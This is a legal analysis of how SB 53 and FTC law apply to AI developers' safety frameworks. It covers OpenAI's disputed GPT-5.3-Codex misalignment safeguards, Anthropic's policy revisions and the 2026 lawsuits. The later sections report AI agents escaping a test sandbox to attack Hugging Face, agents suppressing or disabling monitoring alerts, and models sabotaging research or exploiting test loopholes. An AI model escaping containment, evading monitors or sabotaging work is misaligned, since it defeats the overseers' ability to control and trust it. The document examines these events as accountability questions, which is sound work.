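The legal uncertainty that Stelling and colleagues saw over what violates a framework under SB 53 is greater for some commitments than for others. Few lawyers would struggle to say what violates a promise of annual audits, but experts could argue for months over whether testing was "appropriate". Stelling and colleagues concluded that frameworks might work better as tools for a company's own learning than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account, which is fair for frameworks as a whole but less so for specific promises.

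### A plain breach and a disputed one in the same framework

To illustrate the difference, suppose a developer promises in its framework to retest a model before release if its training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train it, has risen fourfold since the last tests. The developer tests the model at 2 × 10^26 operations, continues training to 10^27, a fivefold rise, and releases the model without retesting it.

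This is a plain breach. The duty to retest arose at 8 × 10^26 operations. The training logs would show that the developer passed that point, and its test records would show that it didn't retest. The attorney general wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous or that the earlier tests were poor. The developer might argue that calculations from abandoned training runs don't count, but that could matter only if excluding them brought the increase below fourfold.

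In the same framework, the developer promises "adequate elicitation" and says it will treat a model as dangerous if it solves at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Suppose the model succeeds in 2% of attempts at each task, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of solving a task at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, so it would solve about 18% of the tasks with 10 attempts per task and about 87% with 100.

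The developer published a danger threshold of 50% but never stated how many attempts the model gets. The expected score is 49.7% with 34 attempts and 50.7% with 35. If the developer allowed 10 attempts, it would report a score well below the threshold and could release the model with ordinary safeguards, but if it allowed 100, it would have to treat the same model as dangerous.

It also didn't define "solves". If the score is the share of all attempts that succeed, it stays at about 2% however many attempts the testers allow. That measure might suit an attack that the target would notice after one failure. But an attacker who can easily retry without being caught cares more about whether the model ever succeeds, so the better measure depends on the kind of attack the developer is trying to prevent.

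The assumption that attempts are independent also matters. A model that always solved one task in fifty and never solved the others would also succeed in 2% of attempts, but its score would stay at 2% whether it had ten attempts per task or a thousand. The developer could have avoided much of the dispute by promising at least 100 attempts per task and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

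### Where a judge could look for the missing number

The attorney general would have to persuade a judge that 10 attempts were not "adequate". SB 53 has no rule for filling such a gap, so the two sides would probably argue about other developers' practices, the company's own records, and what the company says it meant.

SB 53 gives enforcers some basis for judging a developer against outside practice. It requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". OpenAI says its approach draws on industry best practices and on risk-management standards, including one from NIST. A company that writes this has little basis to object if an enforcer compares it with its peers.

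The industry agrees more about the aim of testing than about the method. METR's survey of safety policies lists "full capability elicitation" among their common elements, meaning that companies intend not to underestimate their models. A framework text posted by METR (2025) requires "state-of-the-art elicitation techniques" for the same reason. Neither phrase specifies a number of attempts. Comparison with other developers might show that one attempt was too few, but it would help much less in choosing between 10 and 100.

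The developer could also argue that outside practice is the wrong comparison, since SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow "its own" framework. The act encourages developers to match industry best practice in their transparency reports but expressly does not require it. A judge who read "adequate" to mean "as good as the leading companies" might be imposing a duty the legislature had left out.

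An industry's normal practice can also be poor. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warned that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. If every developer used a method that models could recognise, comparing one developer with the others would make an unreliable test look adequate.

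Internal records could reveal more. Suppose the developer's test plan called for 100 attempts per task, and a manager cut the number to 10 because the release was late. The plan would show that the company's own specialists considered 100 appropriate, and the manager's reason for the cut would be unrelated to the quality of the test. The case against the developer would be weaker if its staff had chosen 10 from the start and recorded that, on earlier models, more attempts had rarely changed the result.

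The developer could correctly object that its internal plan isn't part of the published framework and so doesn't create a separate legal duty, but a judge could still use the plan as evidence of what the developer meant by "adequate." The objection would fail if the framework itself had contained the number and the developer had redacted it before publication, because a redacted rule is still part of the framework.

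The company will also offer its own reading, and could say that it wrote "adequate" because its testers needed to choose the number case by case. Judges have some reason to listen, since the company wrote the document and knows its models best. But if a developer could settle every dispute by explaining what it meant, it could never be found to have broken its framework. In contract law, a judge who can't otherwise resolve an unclear term may read it against the party that wrote it. The same concern about self-serving explanations applies to a framework, even though it is not a contract.

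An interpretation that the company wrote down before the tests would deserve more weight than one its lawyers offered afterwards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in which OpenAI relied on its interpretation of the words "in conjunction with" to defend itself. To establish what a company meant by "adequate elicitation", an investigator would want to see dated instructions to the testers.

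If the records don't address the question and the experts disagree, the developer has the advantage, because the attorney general has to prove the breach. The developer could also raise a fair-notice defence. The attorney general would have a much better chance against a developer that ignored its own testers when they said they needed more attempts.

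## The accusation that OpenAI broke its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the act took effect. It concerned a safeguard that OpenAI had listed in its framework without clearly stating when the safeguard applied.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the *Preparedness Framework*. Five days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without some of the safeguards the framework requires at that level. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

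OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, so it could not argue in February that SB 53 covered only that document. In the reply Nolan reported, the company disputed what the *Preparedness Framework* required but did not deny that the law made that framework binding.

### The rule and what OpenAI did

OpenAI sets out its duties in a table that lists the capability, risk and required safeguards for each level. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It could do so by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or the discovery and use of important security flaws.

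The risk column describes two dangers. Attackers could launch many more attacks, and a model could get around OpenAI's own controls, such as monitoring or the sealed environments in which it runs models. The description of the second begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without a human directing it.

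The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy. One of its four entries requires "large-scale internal deployment" to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Any such duty therefore depended on how widely OpenAI's own staff used GPT-5.3-Codex, whether or not the company released it to the public.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes what the company did about each entry.

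| Safeguard at the High level | When the table requires it | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls | No condition stated | Access controls and other protections for the model's weights |
| Protection against misuse | External deployment | Training to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring, action against accounts, and extra checks on some users |
| Protection against misalignment | Large-scale internal deployment | Monitoring of internal use after the event, which OpenAI said was not adequate for a report on internal risks |
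| Help for cyberdefence | No condition stated | Special access for defenders and free security tools for some software projects |

OpenAI put far more work into misuse than into misalignment. Outside testers spent 3,526 hours looking for weaknesses in one of the misuse monitors. For misalignment, the company had been monitoring its staff's use of its models for five months. It wrote that because this monitoring took place after the activity, it could not prevent harm or stop a model from undermining other safeguards well enough to support a Safeguards Report. OpenAI uses that report to assess whether its protections are sufficient.

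The two sides therefore mostly agreed on what OpenAI had done. OpenAI's defence was that its framework didn't require the misalignment safeguards in this case. In a note in the system card, it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every model with High cybersecurity capability needed them. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and promised to make this clearer in future versions.

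### Two ways to read the table

The wording of the safeguards column favours the Midas Project. OpenAI made the misalignment safeguards conditional on large-scale internal deployment, and could have added autonomy as a second condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

An appendix to the framework supports the same reading. It lists five claims that OpenAI could establish to show that its protection against a misaligned model is sufficient, and the first is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. If the safeguards applied only to autonomous models, OpenAI could never truthfully make that claim about a model that needed them. Judges usually prefer a reading that gives every part of a document some effect. OpenAI could answer that it calls the appendix illustrative, but in the main table only the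 High cybersecurity level refers to the part of the appendix that contains this list.

In a second table, beside long-range autonomy, OpenAI writes that a model with High capabilities in any tracked area requires a "misalignment" safeguards report. On that wording alone, GPT-5.3-Codex would have needed one for biology too, since OpenAI also treated it as High there. But the column is headed "Potential response", and a neighbouring entry refers to a "discovered capability", so OpenAI could argue that it owed this report only once it had found that a model was autonomous.

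OpenAI has a better argument, based on the purpose of the safeguards. Under the framework, staff identify how a deployment could plausibly cause severe harm and choose safeguards to match. The misalignment safeguards address the danger that a model will escape OpenAI's controls, a danger the company described as arising together with autonomy. A model that cannot work for long without help poses less of that danger, so a company might reasonably focus its effort elsewhere.

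That argument assumes OpenAI can tell when a model has become autonomous. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy as a research category, meaning a capability for which the company was still developing threat models and advanced tests. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected to the change because autonomy was emerging rapidly and needed tracking at the top level. If OpenAI's tests are poor, a safeguard that applies only after the company detects autonomy could come too late.

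The two readings would often lead to the same result. If a reliable test showed that a model could work alone for days, both would require the safeguards. If the test showed that it could not, OpenAI would only have to document that result under the Midas Project's reading, and would have to do nothing under its own. The results differ when nobody can tell whether the model can work alone for days, because only the Midas Project's reading then requires OpenAI to add safeguards.

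### How OpenAI judged the model's autonomy

OpenAI was close to that position in February. It said in the system card that it had neither robust evaluations nor an established threshold for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs through a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on these tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The card does not give a TerminalBench score or the score that would have counted as autonomy, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

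Some results in the card suggest the model had become more autonomous. It completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model could still produce new results after tens of hours of analysis.

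Other results support OpenAI. The simulated networks lacked the active defences of a well-protected target, and the model passed a scenario if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. Irregular, a security company, separately tested the model on multi-stage attacks, and it solved none of the problems. A model could therefore make progress on one problem for many hours and still be unable to run a real attack from start to finish.

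OpenAI was more cautious about hacking ability than about autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. On autonomy, it relied partly on a lack of evidence that the model had the ability. Yet the two abilities overlap, since a model that can automate a whole cyberattack can do much of what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy. It is hard to see how OpenAI could confidently rule out long-range autonomy when it could not rule out High cybersecurity ability.

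OpenAI could reply that the definitions differ. Long-range autonomy includes deceiving people where an attack requires it, and a model can reach High by finding security flaws without running a whole attack. But OpenAI said it could not rule out either route to High, so this reply doesn't remove the uncertainty.

The Midas Project also argued that an earlier OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is weaker evidence, because the best model available can still fall short of a threshold. The group made a stronger argument when it said that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent.

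Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex for deception and sabotage and found that it was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models. Apollo warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI had made such an argument about autonomy. But Apollo used short tasks and instructed the model to commit sabotage, so its tests did not show that the model would do so unprompted or could evade monitoring over a long project.

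When newer OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July, they reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The attack is weak evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, but the same defence would be much harder for OpenAI to use for the later models. For Astra, OpenAI described monitoring that covers all agentic uses, including training and evaluation, and lets security staff interrupt dangerous activity. In February, its monitoring of internal use only reviewed activity after the fact.

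### Did OpenAI settle on its reading in time?

OpenAI published its interpretation on the day it released the model, before the reported accusation. That makes the interpretation more credible than an explanation invented for a lawsuit. But the company had noticed the problem only "recently", and its staff were already using the model. An investigator would want drafts or messages from April 2025, when OpenAI adopted the wording, to see whether the company had intended the autonomy condition from the start.

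*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had already summarised the High cybersecurity level that month as "probably" requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The summary doesn't mention an autonomy condition, so the Midas Project did not invent its reading for the dispute. But the word "probably" gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the text was unclear.

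OpenAI adopted this wording before California enacted SB 53, so it may not have expected a court to examine each column. But the company had three months between the governor's signature and when the law took effect to correct any loose drafting. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

OpenAI had promised to change the framework, but in May its *Cyber Safety* page for software developers still linked to the old version. A later version that put autonomy in the safeguards column would show what OpenAI wanted the rule to be from then on, but it would be weak evidence of what the old version required. The company could be correcting a drafting mistake or removing a duty it had failed to meet.

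On balance, the Midas Project's reading is better, because OpenAI wrote the safeguards without an autonomy condition and listed a lack of autonomy as one way to satisfy them. But OpenAI's reading is plausible enough that a judge might impose only a small penalty, or accept that the company lacked fair notice of the stricter rule.

OpenAI's admission that its wording was ambiguous could hurt it more in a deception case than in a case under SB 53. Under deception law, a company is liable if consumers could reasonably take a false meaning from its words, and SB 53's duty to comply has no similar rule.

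### Who can overrule the company

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, but the framework doesn't expressly give the group the same authority over other unclear passages. OpenAI says its leadership appoints the group's members, can act without them and makes all final decisions, although the board can reverse those decisions. An internal ruling on the disputed safeguard would therefore come from people whose company benefits if the safeguard doesn't apply.

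California lawmakers removed third-party audits from SB 53 shortly before its final votes in 2025, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*. An auditor checking the misalignment safeguards would have had to choose between the two readings. Without an auditor, OpenAI can keep using its own reading unless the attorney general sues and a court rejects that reading.

Transformer predicted that catching a company breaking its safety commitments would depend almost entirely on insiders speaking up. But the Midas Project could make its accusation from public documents, because OpenAI had disclosed the weakness of its monitoring. A company with a less candid system card would have been harder to accuse, though it would have risked violating SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

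In February, the California attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state laws, including those on AI transparency and safety, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. By December, it had announced no finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported that the office's November suit against OpenAI makes claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, and focuses on other incidents. The office may have judged the February accusation too weak, or may still be investigating it.

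The Midas Project made a simpler accusation in September under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which had been published by then. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian report based on Fortune's coverage, the group said OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under its *Preparedness Framework*, but the Midas Project objected that this framework has no separate assessment for loss of control.

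Anyone can check whether a system card contains the tiers. If OpenAI assigned them but kept them internal, the dispute would be about whether it had promised to publish them and whether its public summaries met SB 53's reporting requirements. If it never assigned them, the attorney general could allege a breach without deciding how autonomous any of the models were.

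## Changing a published framework, and whether liability makes companies promise less

OpenAI answered the accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex partly by promising to rewrite the disputed rule. Any company that writes its own safety standard can also rewrite it, so the law on changing a promise matters almost as much as the law on breaking one. The FTC has protected customers who relied on an old promise, while SB 53 mainly requires a developer to publish and explain the change.

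### Gateway Learning and customers who relied on the old promise

Gateway Learning sold "Hooked on Phonics" reading products to parents online. Its 2001 privacy policy promised not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and never to give anyone information about children under 13. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Complaint* (2004), the company began renting customers' details to others in April 2003, including their children's gender and age range. On 20 June, it rewrote the policy so it could share names, addresses and phone numbers. It had promised to notify customers of such a change, but it only posted the new text, and it kept renting information it had collected under the old policy. It had earned about $4,608 from the rentals by the time it suspended them around 1 July.

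The FTC alleged that the rentals and the failure to give notice each made Gateway's original promises deceptive. It brought a separate unfairness claim because Gateway had applied the new policy to information that parents had supplied under the old one. In its announcement, the FTC called this its first case over a material change to a privacy policy. Its analysis of the settlement mentioned unwanted direct mail (FTC, 2004), a modest injury compared with the card fraud in Wyndham.

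Gateway settled without admitting a violation and gave up the $4,608. The FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Decision and Order* (2004) barred it from sharing anything it had collected before 20 June 2003 unless the customer expressly agreed. Gateway also needed that agreement before applying any later material change to information it already held, though it could apply a new policy to new information immediately. Visa asked the FTC to clarify that this consent rule did not apply under the main financial privacy statute. The FTC (2004) replied that the order did not interpret or alter that statute, so the settlement did not set one consent rule for every business.

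An AI developer that promised not to train models on customers' conversations would face much the same claim if it changed its policy and then trained on the old conversations. The argument is weaker for a promise about testing. Gateway's customers could not take back what they had handed over, whereas a chatbot subscriber who dislikes a new testing policy can usually cancel. A hospital that signed a three-year contract because the developer promised to retest its model every quarter would be more like Gateway's customers, since it could not easily leave if the developer stopped retesting after six months.

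### Amending a framework before a release

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework every year, but to update it only "as appropriate". The duty to publish a change and a justification within 30 days applies only to a "material modification", according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the act does not define the term. OpenAI's planned change to its cybersecurity rule would clearly be material if it removed a duty, but perhaps not if it only clarified one.

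A developer can amend its framework first and release the model afterwards. Suppose it has promised to give each model 100 attempts at every hacking task, and its managers find that this would delay the next release by three weeks. They could cut the number to 20, publish the new framework with the reason for the change, and release the model the next day. The act doesn't require a waiting period, outside approval, or a good justification. But a developer that cited new research when the real reason was the release date might be making a materially false statement about how it manages risk.

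The 30 days allowed for publishing a change create a harder problem. A developer could adopt a weaker rule on 1 March, release a model under it on 10 March, and publish the rule on 30 March. It would argue that the act lets it modify its framework before publishing the change. The attorney general could answer that the developer has to comply with its published framework, and that on 10 March the public could read only the old one. Both readings have some support in the text. If the developer's transparency report said it had followed its framework, readers would take that to mean the version on its website, so it would also have to word the report carefully. It can avoid the dispute by publishing the change before releasing the model.

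Amending a framework probably does not excuse an earlier breach of it. The penalty section in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no exception for a developer that later changes its framework. If a developer skipped a promised outside review in March and deleted the promise in April, the attorney general could still sue over the skipped review. The FTC took the same approach to Gateway's rentals before June 2003.

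A developer can also limit its own power to amend its framework through the update process that SB 53 requires it to describe. Under Anthropic's voluntary policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. If a developer put such a procedure in its SB 53 framework, the attorney general could challenge an amendment made without the board's approval.

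### What Anthropic dropped and added in version 3.0

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The best-known change was the end of its general commitment to pause, but GovAI found others. Anthropic dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, it would set out an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It also moved a security standard meant to stop governments from stealing model weights into its recommendations for the industry. It removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the policy without explaining why. It kept the protections it already had.

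Besides the regular Risk Reports, Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security and other safety work. The company says it will grade its own progress but calls the goals "not hard commitments". It also promised an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and the public version omits important information.

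Anthropic (2026) said that it changed the framework not only because of the danger of being the only company to pause, but also because its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave unclear results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic added that governments had acted slowly, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place.

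GovAI's analysts at first disliked the new policy. They thought that without the pause commitment, Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, when it could have promised, for example, a minimum number of staff for the roadmap. They came to see the change more favourably because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also thought the old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

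SB 53 would probably not have prevented any of this, even if the voluntary policy had been Anthropic's legal framework. The company published the new text and its reasons on the day the text took effect, which is roughly what the act requires. Shortly before the act came into force, Anthropic wrote that the act would stop developers from abandoning their transparency practices "quietly". A developer can still abandon a safeguard openly, as long as its framework still covers the matters the statute lists.

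Anthropic revised the policy four more times between 2 April and 8 July 2026. An enforcer would have to match each release to the version then in force. This is fairly easy at Anthropic because the company keeps earlier versions on its website, most with the changes marked. SB 53 does not expressly require developers to keep earlier versions online.

### Relaxing safeguards when a rival has weaker ones

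Anthropic's old commitment to pause was never absolute. GovAI describes a clause in the first version that might have let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer coming close to causing a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened this in the second version, which said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate.

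A clause like this makes a commitment much harder to enforce. To prove a breach, the attorney general would have to show what safeguards a rival had at the time, and the rival would hold most of that evidence. The developer could argue that it judged reasonably from what it knew. The position of the clause could also matter in a deception case. Anthropic put it in a footnote, and GovAI found that many readers took the pause commitment as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. An enforcer could argue that the footnote, like small type under a misleading headline, did not correct that impression.

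In version 3.0, Anthropic starts from a lower set of safeguards and promises to do more under certain conditions. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their efforts and delay its own models until it can do so. It also promises a "significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, though it won't necessarily delay a release to do this. These promises push towards more safety, but they are no easier to enforce, because Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough.

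### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

Suppose one developer promises to give its model 100 attempts at each hacking task but gives it only 80. Another promises "appropriate" testing and gives its model 10 attempts per task. The second tested far less, but only the first has clearly broken its framework. A lawyer would have good reason to advise against including a number in the next version of either company's framework.

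The statute limits this retreat somewhat, because a large developer cannot avoid liability by publishing nothing. It must describe its approach to all ten matters the act lists, and the act's definition of catastrophic risk covers nuclear and radiological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic's SB 53 compliance framework covered those dangers when published, although the company later dropped them from its voluntary policy. But the act requires little detail. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The legislature replaced this with a requirement to describe how the developer "approaches" each matter, which a company can meet without giving any numbers.

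Reputation gives companies another reason to be specific. Anthropic lost some trust when it changed its policy, even though it faced no legal penalty. The company also says its old policy pushed it to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons, which suggests that a specific promise can help managers get work done. But criticism fades, and a developer that never made the promise would not have faced it.

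Business customers can insist on detail more effectively than the public can. If a bank will buy a model only from a supplier that states how it tested the model's hacking ability, a developer that removes those details from its documents may lose the sale. The bank can also write the testing method into its contract and sue if the supplier departs from it. But this pressure will mostly produce promises about the dangers that worry the bank, which may care more about fraud than about biological weapons.

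Unfairness law applies even when a company has promised nothing, so it covers some of the conduct that deception law does not. It would be most effective against a developer that skipped cheap, obvious tests and caused real harm to consumers, but it is a poor substitute for a published testing standard when nobody has yet been hurt.

### How companies kept promises that carried no penalty

Liability is probably not the main cause of vague promises, because companies also made them when they faced little risk of a penalty. The White House commitments of 2023 carried no penalty of their own, yet Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that the wording was often too vague to show what a company had to do. Stelling and colleagues found much the same in safety frameworks that companies wrote before SB 53 took effect.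 Companies may have been vague because they did not yet know how to test their models, or because they wanted freedom to change their minds.

Wang and colleagues also measured how far 16 companies had kept the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company used outside testers to attack its models or let only relevant staff access its model weights. For each question, they looked for evidence in what the company had published by the end of 2024 and gave it a point only if they found enough.

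The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and each scored at least 60%.

A company could score low without having broken its word. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish what they had done, and a company might keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories also did little model development, so the commitment on weights barely applied to them. A high score may reflect things a company had planned to do anyway. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, which would also help an enforcer.

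The scores suggest that some companies will do a good deal without a penalty, but they cannot show whether penalties make companies write less. The little evidence on that comes from individual companies. OpenAI wrote less about elicitation in its SB 53 framework than in its *Preparedness Framework*, and it still planned to narrow the disputed rule after the Midas Project's accusation. Both facts fit the objection that liability discourages detail. Anthropic's retreat fits it less well, because the company blamed competition and uncertain tests, and the policy it changed was already separate from its legal duties. A better test would score the same companies' frameworks before and after January 2026 and compare them with frameworks from companies that SB 53 does not cover.

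## The 2026 investigations and lawsuits against frontier developers

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing them and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. This account comes from the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), which the California Attorney General's Office filed against OpenAI on 16 November. By then, the FTC was investigating the company and several other states had sued it, mostly over different harms.

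### The FTC's inquiry

On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, Reuters, 2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack probably did not prompt it. In October, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic.

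Investigating two developers at once could help the FTC challenge vague promises such as "state-of-the-art evaluations". The agency would need to know what other developers were doing at the time, and it could learn some of that from a rival's files.

If the FTC found that either company had misled consumers, it could bring a deception case, though a first violation would normally carry no civil penalty. An unfairness case over the Hugging Face attack would avoid one objection the FTC raised when it withdrew the Rytr order, because the harm had already happened. But the agency would still have to show substantial injury to consumers, and the immediate victim was another company.

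### Lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT's users

The states' earlier cases were about what ChatGPT told people. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in June under the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices law. The office pleads OpenAI's public statements from personal knowledge and everything else "upon information and belief", which means it believes those facts but cannot yet vouch for them directly. Most cases about broken promises start this way because the promises are public but the company holds the evidence of what it did.

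By mid-November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot hurts children and that it deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt or kill themselves or others, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). They also say it pretends to be compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. OpenAI replied in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

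These claims suit consumer law well because the people allegedly harmed were OpenAI's own users. SB 53 would be of little use in these cases because its definition of catastrophic risk requires a single large incident, which excludes separate deaths, however many there are.

### A private suit against five developers

Four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, brought their own case under the Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their models and no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

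Much of their evidence consists of the companies' own warnings. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at about 25%. They also cite Anthropic's warning, in a filing for its planned share sale, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

Warnings like these make it harder to argue that the companies hid the danger, and so better support a claim of unfair conduct than one of deception. To sue under the UCL, the groups must also have lost money or property themselves, a requirement that applies to private plaintiffs but not to the attorney general.

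### How California came to sue

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month while continuing to monitor the rest of the industry, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta also said in September that he was examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

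The state says OpenAI answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

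California pleads its whole complaint on information and belief. The lawsuit may help it get the records it says OpenAI withheld, because each side can normally demand documents and sworn testimony from the other.

### The assurances California calls misleading

The state alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public and users of its services". In the introduction to its complaint, the state attributes several assurances to OpenAI and describes conduct that it says contradicted them.

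| What OpenAI allegedly assured the public | What California says happened |
|---|---|
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It left out or removed protections during training and experiments, and carried on despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models |
| It monitored its models robustly and kept experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, then learned of the attack from the victim |
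| It tested models in sandboxes (sealed test environments) strong enough to hold them | The environment was "flawed and exploitable", and agents reached the public internet |

The introduction paraphrases these assurances, but a judge will want the exact words. A court dismissed two deception counts against D-Link because the FTC had not pleaded them in enough detail. "We monitor every test" would be much easier to prove false than "we take monitoring seriously", which is close to puffery.

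California's allegation about removed safeguards is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could argue that removing refusals and filters was sound practice for a test meant to measure the model's capabilities without them. The state would then need to show that OpenAI had told the public the protections stayed on, or that it removed them without making sure the test environment could contain the model.

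The allegation about oversight is stronger because records can settle the facts. Monitoring logs should show whether anyone was watching, what alerts they received and how they responded. The state says OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs. Which of the two happened could affect the penalty, because staff who ignored an alert knew about the problem, while staff who missed it may have had poor tools. Either failure could make a promise of constant oversight misleading under the UCL, which does not require intent.

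After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, NPR reported. The state also cites an October disclosure that agents OpenAI used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press. That is good evidence that the monitoring was weak, but it is less useful for showing what OpenAI knew when it gave its earlier assurances, since the company might have discovered the weakness later.

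OpenAI disclosed in its February system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that its monitoring of internal use came too late to prevent harm. It could argue in partial defense that it had told the public about the gap, but California could use the same passage to show that OpenAI knew about the gap five months before the attack. The card would also do little to correct a confident assurance elsewhere if readers of that assurance never saw the card.

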